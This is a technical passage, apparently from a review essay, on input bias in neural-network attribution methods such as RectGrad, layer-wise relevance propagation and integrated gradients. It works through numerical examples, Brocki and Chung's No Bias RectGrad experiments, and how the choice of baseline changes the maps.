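In the experiment, Kindermans and colleagues limited each pixel's shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The cat still appeared in the gradient × input map and in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline. It did not appear with PatternAttribution, which bases its reference point on how the training data vary and so compensates for the shift.

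The shift that added a cat to the dataset was tailored to one image, and nobody would make it by accident. A more realistic concern is that two teams could use different pixel ranges and get conflicting maps from equivalent models. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would have prevented many of these failures, though it would not prevent those caused by every possible transformation. A shared pixel range would make the teams' maps agree, but multiplying by the input would still hide whichever colour was at zero.

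### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to divide the class score among the input features. The score becomes the relevance of the output unit, and LRP distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. LRP has no obvious multiplication by the input at the end.

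The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among the units below according to how much each contributed to its weighted sum. If aᵢ is the activation of a lower unit, wᵢⱼ its weight to unit j above, and zⱼ the weighted sum of unit j including its constant, the relevance of the lower unit is

rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · rⱼ

ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator to prevent division by values close to zero. At the input, aᵢ is the pixel value, so a pixel with value zero contributes nothing and therefore receives no relevance.

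Now suppose the four-pixel score is the weighted sum of a hidden ReLU unit h, and the output is y = 2h. With black at zero, h is 2.8 and y is 5.6. All 5.6 is assigned to h, then divided among the pixels in proportion to their contributions to h. The mid-grey pixel contributed 1.5 of the 2.8, so it receives (1.5 / 2.8) × 5.6 = 3. Gradient × input also gives 3, since the gradient for this pixel is 2 × 3 = 6 and its value is 0.5. Both methods give the black pixel 0.

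Shrikumar and colleagues proved the general result in 2016. When LRP crosses two layers, it divides by the activation of each active unit between them, which cancels the same activation it multiplied by when assigning relevance to that unit. At the output, the initial relevance cancels the remaining denominator, leaving the pixel value times the product of the weights along each path. Adding up the paths gives the pixel value times the gradient. In both methods, an inactive ReLU unit passes nothing back, and max-pooling passes everything back to the most active unit.

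According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input only when ε is zero and the network has no nonlinear operations besides ReLU and max-pooling. The equivalence does not hold for LSTMs, which process sequences such as text, because they multiply activations together. Kim and colleagues relied on the equivalence when they left ε-LRP out of their numerical comparisons on CIFAR-10, which already included gradient × input.

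Where the equivalence holds, basic LRP also depends on which colour is zero. If mid-grey is encoded as zero, the pixels in the two-layer example receive scores of (4, −1.2, 0, 0.8), and the constant receives the remaining 2. The mid-grey pixel's score drops to zero, although the network computes the same function.

ε-LRP can hide pixels even when it is not equivalent to gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues showed that it multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which f(z)/z replaces the slope of each activation function f. With tanh, for example, the resulting map differs from gradient × input, but a pixel with value zero still gets zero attribution.

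Not all LRP rules have this fault, however. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) distinguishes the basic rule from others that treat positive and negative contributions separately and are not equivalent to gradient × input. These contributions are still activation times weight, so such a rule would also give nothing to a zero pixel if applied at the input layer. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls ε-LRP's inability to assign relevance to zero inputs an obvious sign of bias and recommends special rules for the input layer.

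One such rule, the w²-rule from Deep Taylor Decomposition, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. In the two-layer example, the squared weights are 16, 4, 9 and 1, so the pixels receive about 3.0, 0.7, 1.7 and 0.2. The black pixel now has the highest score, and changing which shade is encoded as zero does not affect the scores. Brocki and Chung remark, without testing it, that LRP shares RectGrad's input bias. This is true of the basic rule but not of every LRP rule. A drawback of the w²-rule is that any two images that produce the same value of h in this example get the same map, even if their pixels are completely different.

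## Does removing the multiplication bring the hidden pixels back?

If the final multiplication hides black or grey pixels, the simplest correction is to leave it out. Brocki and Chung proposed this in 2020 and presented their paper at the IEEE conference BigComp in 2021. Their method, No Bias RectGrad, keeps RectGrad's threshold at every ReLU layer but uses the gradient that reaches the pixels as the final map. They compared it with ordinary RectGrad on photographs with a planted black box, on faces with sunglasses, and on grey owls.

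### The corrected formula

Let R₀ be the gradient that arrives at the pixels after all the thresholds (Kim and colleagues write it as R⁽¹⁾). The correction replaces

M = x · R₀

with

M = R₀

In practice, removing the multiplication means deleting a line of code. The TensorFlow program that Kim and colleagues published only changes how the gradient passes through a ReLU. The user then multiplies the resulting gradient by the input and sets negative values to zero. The corrected map is the gradient before these two steps.

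The first formula leaves out one step of RectGrad as Kim and colleagues defined it, the removal of negative products. They also skipped that step in their experiments, so the formula matches the maps there. The table below applies each version to the four-pixel image from the previous section, where the gradient is (−4, 2, 3, 1). That model has no ReLU, so the thresholds have no effect.

| Version | Scores if black is 0 | Scores if mid-grey is 0 |
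|---|---|---|
| RectGrad as originally defined | 0, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9 | 2, 0, 0, 0.4 |
| RectGrad with negative scores kept | 0, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9 | 2, −0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| No Bias RectGrad | −4, 2, 3, 1 | −4, 2, 3, 1 |

The corrected scores are the same on both colour scales. They also match in a deep network if its first-layer constants compensate for the shift, because the hidden activations, gradients and thresholds then stay the same. The No Bias version of RectGrad therefore passes the input invariance test of Kindermans and colleagues, which ordinary RectGrad fails.

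But the black pixel only reappears if the map keeps negative scores. Its gradient is −4 because brightening it would lower the class score, and the same is probably true of many objects that a network recognises by their darkness. If a user drops the multiplication but still clips negative values to zero, the scores become (0, 2, 3, 1) and the black pixel vanishes again. This is an easy mistake to make. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, had themselves suggested clipping negative gradients to find the pixels that do most to raise the score. The formula M = R₀ involves no clipping, but the display can still hide a pixel. Kim and colleagues summed the scores for red, green and blue, so gradients of 2, −2 and 0 would cancel out.

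Brocki and Chung also write the backward rule differently from Kim and colleagues. Their 2020 formula adds up the gradients from the layer above without multiplying them by the connecting weights, presumably by mistake, since their 2019 formula includes the weights. The 2019 formula isn't equivalent to the original either, because it applies the threshold to each gradient from above separately, before weighting and adding them. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 and feeds two units whose gradients are 3 and 1, through weights of −1 and 1. Under the original rule, the gradient reaching the lower unit is −3 + 1 = −2, so its importance score is 2 × (−2) = −4, and a threshold of zero blocks it. Under the 2019 formula, both products (2 × 3 and 2 × 1) exceed zero, so the −2 passes. Kim and colleagues' code is a better starting point for reproducing the correction than these formulas.

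### A planted black box

For their first experiment, Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and placed a black box on 2,000 of them. They trained a network with three convolutional layers to tell the two groups apart, which reached 99.8% accuracy on test images. RectGrad gave every pixel inside the box a score of exactly zero, while No Bias RectGrad produced nonzero scores there.

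The zeros follow from the algebra, so an untrained network would have produced them too. The experiment is still useful because the box was the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the network must have relied on it in some way. This rules out the defense that RectGrad leaves the box blank because the network ignored it.

The nonzero scores are harder to interpret. A network can detect a box by its edges and make no use of most of its interior. Take a row of seven pixels that crosses a box:

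0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8

Suppose each hidden unit takes two neighbouring pixels, subtracts the left one from the right one, subtracts a further 0.1, and passes the result through a ReLU. The class score is the sum of these units. Only the unit at the right edge of the box is active, with a value of 0.8 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.7. The gradient for the seven pixels is therefore

0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0

The −1 belongs to the last black pixel and the 1 to the bright pixel beside it. Multiplying by the input leaves only the bright pixel, with an attribution of 0.8. Removing the multiplication restores the last black pixel. The other two black pixels correctly stay at zero, because a small change to either has no effect on the network's score. A map that filled in the whole box would look more convincing to a person but would misdescribe this network.

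A nonzero score also doesn't prove that a pixel matters, since the plain gradient was also nonzero on the uninformative patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A useful control would be to put the black box on all the images, train the network on some other task, and see whether No Bias RectGrad gives the now useless box lower scores. Brocki and Chung's experiment has no such control, so it shows that the corrected method can highlight black pixels, but not that it highlights the ones that matter.

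### Sunglasses

Brocki and Chung had first run into the problem in 2019, while working on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained without class labels. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. They trained theirs on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face pictures annotated for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat. It compressed each image of 128 by 128 pixels into 400 numbers.

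An autoencoder has no class score to differentiate, so Brocki and Chung constructed a replacement. They averaged the latent representations of images with an attribute, such as eyeglasses, and subtracted the average for images without it. The difference is the attribute's concept vector, z_c. The concept score of a particular image is the dot product of this vector with the image's own latent representation z:

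S = z_c · z

This score is high when the image's representation points in the same direction as the concept vector. The score's derivatives with respect to the pixels give an attribution map, and any backward rule, including RectGrad's, can replace the chain rule.

The 2019 maps for "eyeglasses" highlighted the right region of the face but left the glasses themselves dark. A map for "wearing hat" also highlighted bright areas unrelated to the hat, such as the person's teeth and parts of a racket.

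To find out whether the concept score or the map was at fault, Brocki and Chung inserted black squares into some photographs and blue squares into others. For each colour, they computed concept scores for 20,000 images, half of them with a square. The scores were clearly higher for images with a square of either colour, so the encoder had detected the black squares as well as the blue ones. The map highlighted the blue square, but for the black one "only the edges are partly highlighted". They concluded that the gradient calculation was at fault and called for a better gradient method or a different normalisation.

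This comparison is good evidence that the map missed something the model had encoded, but it doesn't show that the multiplication was the cause. The 2019 paper shows maps made with both Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, but it doesn't specify which rule produced the black-square map, and none of its formulas multiplies by the input. Clipping negative gradients could also have hidden a black square.

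To address this gap, Brocki and Chung compared RectGrad with and without the multiplication in their 2020 experiment, again using the concept "eyeglasses" but choosing images of people in dark sunglasses. With the multiplication, the lenses stayed dark in the map while the skin around them lit up. Without it, the lenses were no longer suppressed. Both maps use the same gradient, so the multiplication clearly caused the difference in this case. Lenses in a photograph are rarely pure black, but the multiplication also dims pixels that are nearly black.

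It is unclear whether the lenses should be highlighted. The concept vector is an average over many pairs of glasses, so the score may depend on the frames, the bridge over the nose, or the missing eyes. It may also depend on attributes that often occur with glasses. Brocki and Chung warned in 2019 that correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, have intertwined latent representations. A direct test of the lenses would be to paint skin and eyes over them and measure how far the concept score falls. The 2020 paper instead relies on how the maps look and on scatter plots that relate the scores to the pixel values.

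### Grey owls

The third experiment tested whether scaling the pixel values differently would solve the problem. Brocki and Chung used ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, and photographs from the ImageNet class "great grey owl". They scaled the pixel values to between −0.5 and 0.5, which puts zero at mid-grey. RectGrad then suppressed pixels close to that grey, including much of the owl, but No Bias RectGrad did not.

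A grey feather with a stored value of 140 out of 255 becomes about 0.05 on this scale, and a pale feather at 230 becomes about 0.40. If both pixels have the same gradient, RectGrad gives the pale feather about eight times the score. A nearly black pixel in the owl's eye, at 10, becomes about −0.46, so its score is large but has the opposite sign to its gradient.

The scatter plots show this pattern, but they can't show anything about the owl or the network. In a plot of x · R₀ against x, the points must converge on zero where x is zero, whatever the values of R₀. Removing the multiplication removes this constraint, so the plots confirm that the correction does what its formula implies. They would look similar in this respect if the gradients were random.

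The corrected scores may also be legitimately related to brightness. If a network recognises owls partly by their dark eyes, dark pixels may deserve higher scores than pale ones. A scatter plot can't show whether such a relation comes from the model or the attribution method, except in the obvious case where the method forces the scores to zero at a particular colour.

These maps are also hard to judge by eye. ResNet50 may have identified the owl from its face or from the branches behind it, so a map that covers the whole bird isn't necessarily better than one with holes in its grey feathers. Kim and colleagues also assumed that a good map falls on the object when they argued that RectGrad was better than earlier methods. Brocki and Chung object to that standard, warning that a map can satisfy visual criteria without explaining the model, yet two of their own three experiments depend on it.

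### Should an attribution map look clean?

Multiplying by the input makes a map look sharper, so removing the multiplication can make the map look noisier. Brocki and Chung do not regard this as a serious objection, because a noisy map may accurately reflect a network that depends on scattered pixels, a possibility Smilkov and colleagues had also considered. If a user wants a smoother map, Brocki and Chung would denoise it in a separate step after attribution and disclose that step.

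This separation is useful in practice because a reader can compare the gradient before and after blurring and see what the blurring removed. With ordinary RectGrad, the reader sees only the product of the gradient and the input, and can't tell whether a dark area had no gradient or was black in the photograph.

No Bias RectGrad is only partly consistent with this advice. It keeps RectGrad's thresholds, which remove noise inside the backward pass and, at q = 98, block the gradient at about 98% of the units in each layer. If the noise may be true information, the thresholds may delete it, just as the multiplication does. Taken to its conclusion, Brocki and Chung's argument is a reason to use the plain gradient, with any smoothing declared separately, rather than their own correction. The corrected method makes most sense for someone who accepts Kim and colleagues' case for the thresholds and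 objects only to the final multiplication.

### Missing tests and later work

Brocki and Chung did not run either of the two standard checks on their corrected maps. One check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes. The other removes the highest-scoring pixels to see whether the model gets worse at its task. Brocki and Chung suggested that multiplication by the input may explain why some maps change little when the weights are randomised, but they did not test this.

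Kim and colleagues tested the original RectGrad with pixel removal in 2019. They replaced the pixels it ranked highest, or lowest, with a constant value and retrained a CIFAR-10 network on the altered images. Their results don't necessarily apply to the corrected version, which could do better or worse, because dropping the multiplication changes the ranking. In the four-pixel example with black at zero, RectGrad ranks the near-white pixel above the dark grey one (0.9 against 0.4), whereas No Bias RectGrad ranks it below (1 against 2).

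Brocki and Chung (2022) later developed their own removal test in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*. They blurred the pixels that a method ranked as most important and measured how quickly the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell. Blurring can itself confuse a network, so they also tried masks taken from unrelated images to estimate how much of the drop came from the blurring alone. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad. All four did better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did best when they blurred up to a fifth of the pixels. They did not test either version of RectGrad, although the model was similar to the one they had used for the owls. Their version of Integrated Gradients used a black baseline, so it also gave black pixels a score of zero.

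Wang and colleagues describe RectGrad's threshold rule in their 2024 review, but the correction, No Bias RectGrad, seems to have attracted much less attention. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the open web found no later study that uses it, repeats its experiments or criticises it directly, though a full citation index might list one. The case for it therefore still rests on the algebra and the three experiments from 2020.

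## Is multiplying by the input a mistake, or the answer to a different question?

Brocki and Chung treat the final multiplication as a source of bias, and their correction removes that step. But multiplying by the input can also be a way to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the model's output, which the gradient alone doesn't measure. For that purpose, zero can be the right attribution for a black pixel.

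### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The weights are the gradient. Another dollar adds $10 to the final capital if it goes into the second investment but only $1.05 if it goes into the first, so a person with money to spare should choose the second. Suppose this person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The second investment ranks higher by weight and the first ranks higher by weight times value, and both rankings are correct.

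Ancona and colleagues call an attribution method local if it describes how the output responds to very small changes to the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline. The plain gradient is local, and gradient × input is global. They consider global methods usually more desirable for explanation, while local methods suit tasks such as finding a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier fail. Other writers use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction, and in that sense both kinds are local.

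*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the same distinction and recommends comparing local and global methods separately. This is a problem for Brocki and Chung's comparison of RectGrad with and without multiplying by the input, because removing that step also changes what the map measures.

In the four-pixel example with black at zero, the black pixel has the largest weight, which matters to someone who wants to know how to change the score. But it adds nothing to the score at its current value, so someone who wants to know which pixels add up to the score can ignore it.

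### Completeness and integrated gradients

A global attribution should be complete, meaning that the attributions of all the features add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. Gradient × input is complete for the four-pixel model with black at zero, but not in general. In the small saturation network described earlier, with output y = 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q), it assigns both inputs an attribution of zero at p = q = 1, even though the output has risen from 0 to 1.

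Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. With a straight path from a baseline image u to the actual image x, the average gradient times the pixel's total change is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(u + t(x − u))/∂xᵢ dt

Here t is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the saturation network, along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each input is 1 until halfway, where the hidden unit switches off, and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so each receives an attribution of 0.5. These add up to 1, which equals the change in the output.

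Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Over a very short step along the path, the change in the score is the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in the score:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(u)

A program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the attributions add up to approximately the right total and adding steps if they don't.

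Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so many different attributions can satisfy it. Ancona and colleagues defined a stricter property, Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any n features to add up to the drop in the score when those features are set to zero. They proved that gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP satisfy it for every n only if the model is linear, in which case all four give the same map. In a deep network, a pixel's integrated gradient therefore doesn't reliably predict how the score would change if that pixel alone were set to zero.

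Completeness doesn't justify the multiplication in RectGrad. RectGrad's thresholds discard most of the gradient inside the network, so the remaining products need not add up to the score or to any difference in scores. As explained earlier, when both inputs of the saturation network are 0.2, RectGrad gives each input zero, although the output is 0.4. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.2.

RectGrad also fails Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement of implementation invariance, that two networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. Suppose a hidden unit has an importance score of 10 and the threshold is 6, so its gradient passes. If we replace the unit with two identical copies and halve their outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, but each copy has a score of 5, and a threshold that stays near 6 blocks both. RectGrad's final multiplication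 by the input is thus a global step applied to a quantity that no longer has a global interpretation.

### Why the baseline gets zero

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents that alternative. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline doesn't change along the path, so it can't have contributed to the difference between the two scores, and its attribution has to be zero.

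*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, lists this property as an axiom called missingness, from Lundberg and Lee (2017). The input bias that Brocki and Chung describe is partly the same property. They object to a pixel getting zero attribution because of its colour, and missingness requires that zero whenever the colour matches the baseline.

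In the earlier example of a black ball on a white background, the background gets all the credit with a black baseline, because only the background pixels change, while the ball gets all the credit with a white baseline. Both maps are mathematically correct, but most people who ask why a network recognised a ball have the comparison with white in mind.

Sarpong and Commey give a simpler example with the function f = x₁·x₂ and both inputs equal to 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so it receives 1 and x₁ receives 0, even though setting x₁ to zero would make the output zero. A feature can therefore be essential to the prediction and still receive zero attribution because it has the same value in the baseline.

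The choice of baseline can also affect the sign of an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The map highlighted spots that seemed to be lesions, with negative attributions inside them and positive ones around the edges. The researchers took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

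Another explanation is possible if the lesions are dark. Suppose a lesion pixel has a value of 0.2, healthy tissue has a value of 0.5, and the network is linear with a weight of −1, so darker pixels raise the disease score. Relative to black, the lesion pixel contributes −1 × 0.2 = −0.2, which looks like evidence against disease. Relative to healthy tissue, it contributes −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3. A doctor would normally compare a diseased retina with a healthy one rather than with a black image.

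### Does another baseline solve the problem?

In the four-pixel example, a white baseline gives attributions of (4, −1.6, −1.5, −0.1). They sum to 0.8, which is the image's score of 2.8 minus the all-white image's score of 2. The black pixel now has the highest attribution, while the near-white pixel's is close to zero, and a pure white pixel's would be exactly zero.

An obvious next step is to use both baselines and average the results:

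| Pixel | Black baseline | White baseline | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dark grey (0.2) | 0.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Near-white (0.9) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Averaging the two maps moves the blind spot to grey rather than removing it. The mid-grey pixel now gets zero because its two attributions cancel. In a linear model, the average is [wx + w(x − 1)] / 2 = w(x − 0.5), which is what a single mid-grey baseline would give.

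Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation and gives (2, 1, 1.5, 0.5), half the absolute value of each weight. This holds for any linear model with pixel values between 0 and 1, because |w|·x + |w|·(1 − x) = |w|. The procedure treats all colours equally here, but it only recovers the plain gradient without its signs, and the attributions no longer add up to a difference in scores.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe, uses many baselines drawn from the training data:

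EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∂S(u + t(x − u))/∂xᵢ]

The average, E, runs over random training images u and random values of t between 0 and 1. In a linear model the attribution equals wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the mean value of that pixel in the training data, so a pixel at its mean gets zero. According to Sarpong and Commey, the mean ImageNet image is a uniform grey, so a linear model's attribution map would again lose much of a grey owl. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) repeats the claim that averaging over baselines significantly improves several methods. This could be true overall even if the maps still suppress average colours.

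Because deep networks are not linear, averaging over several baselines can work better than using one. Suppose a network detects a particular shade of grey. Its score is 0.1 when a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and falls linearly to 0 at 0.3 and at 0.7. For a pixel at 0.5, the attribution is 0.1 with either a black or a white baseline, so the two do not cancel and their average is also 0.1. A mid-grey baseline gives zero. The plain gradient is also zero, because the score is flat around 0.5. In this case, averaging over black and white baselines reveals a pixel that dropping the multiplication would hide.

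Whether the attributions cancel therefore depends on how the network responds to grey. They cancel if the score rises steadily from black to white, because the effect of grey is then halfway between theirs, and they add up if grey itself triggers a response. A real network probably does some of both, and the attribution map doesn't show which pixels have lost their scores by cancellation.

Researchers have proposed several other baselines for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores close to zero and carries no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the map would include artefacts of the change. They consider both a black image and an image of random noise suitable, though they note that black may show edges more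 cleanly. A noise baseline hides no particular colour, but it dims individual pixels that happen to match it.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined the choice of baseline in the online journal *Distill* in 2020. According to Sarpong and Commey, the three researchers objected that a zero baseline confuses a pixel's importance with its distance from zero, and that a mean image can be very atypical. They also found, by the same account, that changing from a zero baseline to the mean can reverse the sign of most attributions. This could happen in a linear model, where the attribution changes sign for every pixel whose value lies between the two baselines. In a dark photograph, that could be most of the pixels.

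Sarpong and Commey conclude that zero is almost always the wrong baseline for images and prefer a blurred copy or the mean image, but neither removes the problem. A slightly blurred copy matches the original wherever the image is smooth, so the interior of a large black box would still get zero attribution. Heavier blurring changes the interior too, but the interior's attribution then depends on the colours that spread in from outside.

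XRAI, a 2019 method, divides an image into regions and averages the integrated gradients in each one. As Sarpong and Commey note, this makes the map easier to read without changing the underlying attribution. With a black baseline, a completely black region still gets a score of zero, but a black area could appear highlighted if its region also includes the bright edge of the object.

### Baselines made for a particular question

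The same photograph without the planted black box is a more natural baseline than any of these. In the previous section's row of seven pixels, (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8), the network responds to the right edge of the box with a score of 0.7. The baseline is then a row of seven pixels that are all 0.8, which scores 0.

Only the three box pixels change along the path. As they darken, the edge unit switches on one eighth of the way along, and the last black pixel has a gradient of −1 from there to the end. Its average gradient is therefore −0.875, and multiplying this by its total change of −0.8 gives an attribution of 0.7. The other two black pixels get zero because the network doesn't use them. With an all-black baseline, the same calculation gives 0.7 to the bright pixel on the other side of the edge.

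So multiplication doesn't prevent a black pixel from getting credit. Integrated gradients gives full credit to a black pixel here because the baseline is the same photograph without the box. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing what to remove. Brocki and Chung had the original photographs without the boxes, but no such image exists for an ordinary photograph of an owl or a person in sunglasses. Someone would have to paint in what lies behind the object, and the attributions would depend on what they painted.

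Researchers who study language models often construct the comparison themselves. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, attribute a model's output to components inside it, such as attention heads or neurons. Each test case has a base prompt and a counterfactual prompt with a different correct next word. For grammatical agreement, for example, the prompts might begin "The keys" and "The key". The language-model version of gradient × input is then

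score of component H = (h(base) − h(counterfactual)) · ∂ℓ/∂H

where h is the component's activation and ℓ measures the model's preference for the base answer over the counterfactual one. Integrated gradients uses the same difference, but averages the gradient between the two prompts.

Here a zero is much easier to interpret. If a component has the same activation for "keys" and "key", it can't make the model choose "are" instead of "is". It may still be necessary for both answers, for instance by detecting that a verb should come next. Such a component gets zero because it is already present in the baseline, like x₁ in the product x₁·x₂, but the reader can see from the two prompts what the comparison leaves out.

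Arora and colleagues found a better way than these products to locate important components. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a score for each component. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the highest-scoring components, pushes the activations of the others towards their counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. They proved that the first update is equivalent to the gradient product above. With further training, the method significantly outperformed both the product and integrated gradients on a benchmark of twelve task and model combinations, with models up to Llama 3.1 8B. It still uses a counterfactual prompt for comparison but no longer relies on a single gradient to estimate the effect.

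They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who proved that methods that are complete and linear (so that attributions for a sum of models are the sum of their attributions) can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes. This limits the defence of multiplication, because a user who asks what would happen if the sunglasses were slightly lighter is asking a local question, and completeness does not guarantee that a global map can answer it.

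### Including the network's constants

Choosing a baseline is one way to make the attributions add up. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* does without a baseline and instead gives credit to the constants inside the network. For a ReLU network with inputs x and constants b, it proves that

S(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂S/∂bⱼ

The second sum supplies the 1 that went missing from the four-pixel map when mid-grey became zero. The constants include those from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. The paper reports that these are often much larger than the explicit constants.

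The paper also proves that an attribution map can't in general have two desirable properties at once. One is completeness, which it defines more loosely as the ability to recover the score from the map and the image. The other is weak dependence, which means that within any region where a ReLU network behaves as a linear function, the map should depend only on that function and not on where the image lies. The plain gradient has this property. A linear function of D pixels has D weights and a constant, but a map has only D numbers, so it must lose some information.

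To show what integrated gradients loses, the paper uses a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are larger. At (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at the first point and (2.5, 3.5) at the second. The ranking reverses at the second point because most of the path from zero to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ matters more. This reversal is a fault only if the user wants to know the sensitivity at the point itself, since both results correctly describe how the output grew from zero.

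Full-gradients have both properties because they list the inputs and the constants separately. This can make them less informative about the image. In the saturation network at p = q = 1, the inputs get zero and the outer constant gets the full 1, so the attribution is complete but gives the inputs no credit for changing the output.

The constants of a convolutional layer have positions, so FullGrad, the map based on this method, can display them over the image. It takes the absolute values of gradient × input and of each constant's contribution, rescales them, and adds them. Gradient × input still gives zero to any pixel stored as zero, so a black pixel can appear in the map only through the constants of units in its area, which reflect the network's response to the surrounding patch. The paper mentions removing the multiplication as an option, but FullGrad keeps it because it produced the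 sharpest maps.

In one of the paper's tests, FullGrad outperformed the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the heatmap method Grad-CAM at finding pixels that a VGG-16 network could do without. The test turned the lowest-scoring pixels black and measured how much the output changed. Pixels that are already black stay the same, so a map does better on this test if it gives them low scores, whether or not the network depends on them.

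The formula above depends on the network being linear in small regions. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, don't have this property because they multiply and divide activations by one another. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that multiplying two signals makes the attributions add up to twice the output, and dividing one by another makes them add up to zero. For example, f = x² at x = 3 has an output of 9 and a gradient of 6, so gradient × input gives 18. For f = x₁/(x₁ + x₂), scaling both inputs by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so the two gradient × input values add up to zero.

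Their correction, LibraGrad, treats some of these factors as constants in the backward pass, including the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation, so that the attributions add up again. They tested it on ViT-B, an image transformer, by removing the highest-scoring parts of each image. Higher results are better on their measure, and a random ranking averaged 26.9 over four datasets. The correction raised the average for gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on a set of X-rays it lowered the result from 25.5 to 21.6. It helped FullGrad+ much more, raising the average from 48.1 to 62.8. FullGrad+ also adds up activation times gradient at every layer, so restoring completeness evidently isn't enough to make a good map from pixel values alone.

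### Reporting the comparison

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that their map is the only correct one. Otherwise, it is expected of a method that makes a comparison. They propose a ten-item checklist of what studies that use attribution should report. Two of the items are the baseline (or the distribution of baselines and the number of samples) and how the researchers processed the scores for display, for example by taking absolute values, clipping or smoothing.

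For a RectGrad map, this would mean reporting the pixel range, which colour has the value zero, whether the method multiplies by the input, what happens to negative scores, and how the three colour channels are combined. The display can matter as much as the method. Taking absolute values helped FullGrad on its pixel-removal tests but hurt it on a task that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the sign shows which strokes to erase.

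Readers who are told the baseline know that a black area would have received zero in any case, but not how the network responds to that area. Publishing the unmultiplied gradient alongside the product would add this information with almost no extra computation, since a program has to compute the gradient first anyway.

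## Does the input still show through once the multiplication is gone?

Without the final multiplication, a pixel's value no longer directly scales its score. But the image still determines which hidden units are active, and RectGrad's backward rule selects among those units in a way that favours patterns resembling the image, so the map can still resemble it. Nie and colleagues found this effect with Guided Backpropagation and called it partial image recovery.

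### An example with eight units

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate the effect with a diagram of eight hidden units and an input of two numbers. As a numerical example of such a diagram, suppose the image is (1, 0), with one white pixel and one black pixel, so it points along 0°. The eight units have weight vectors of length 1, evenly spaced around the circle at 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and so on. Each unit's weighted sum is then the cosine of its angle, so the four units within 90° of the image are active and the other four are not.

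Suppose the gradient that arrives from the class score is +1 at the two active units above the horizontal axis and −1 at the two below it. Rounded to two decimals, the active units are:

| Angle | Weight vector | Activation | Arriving gradient | Importance score |
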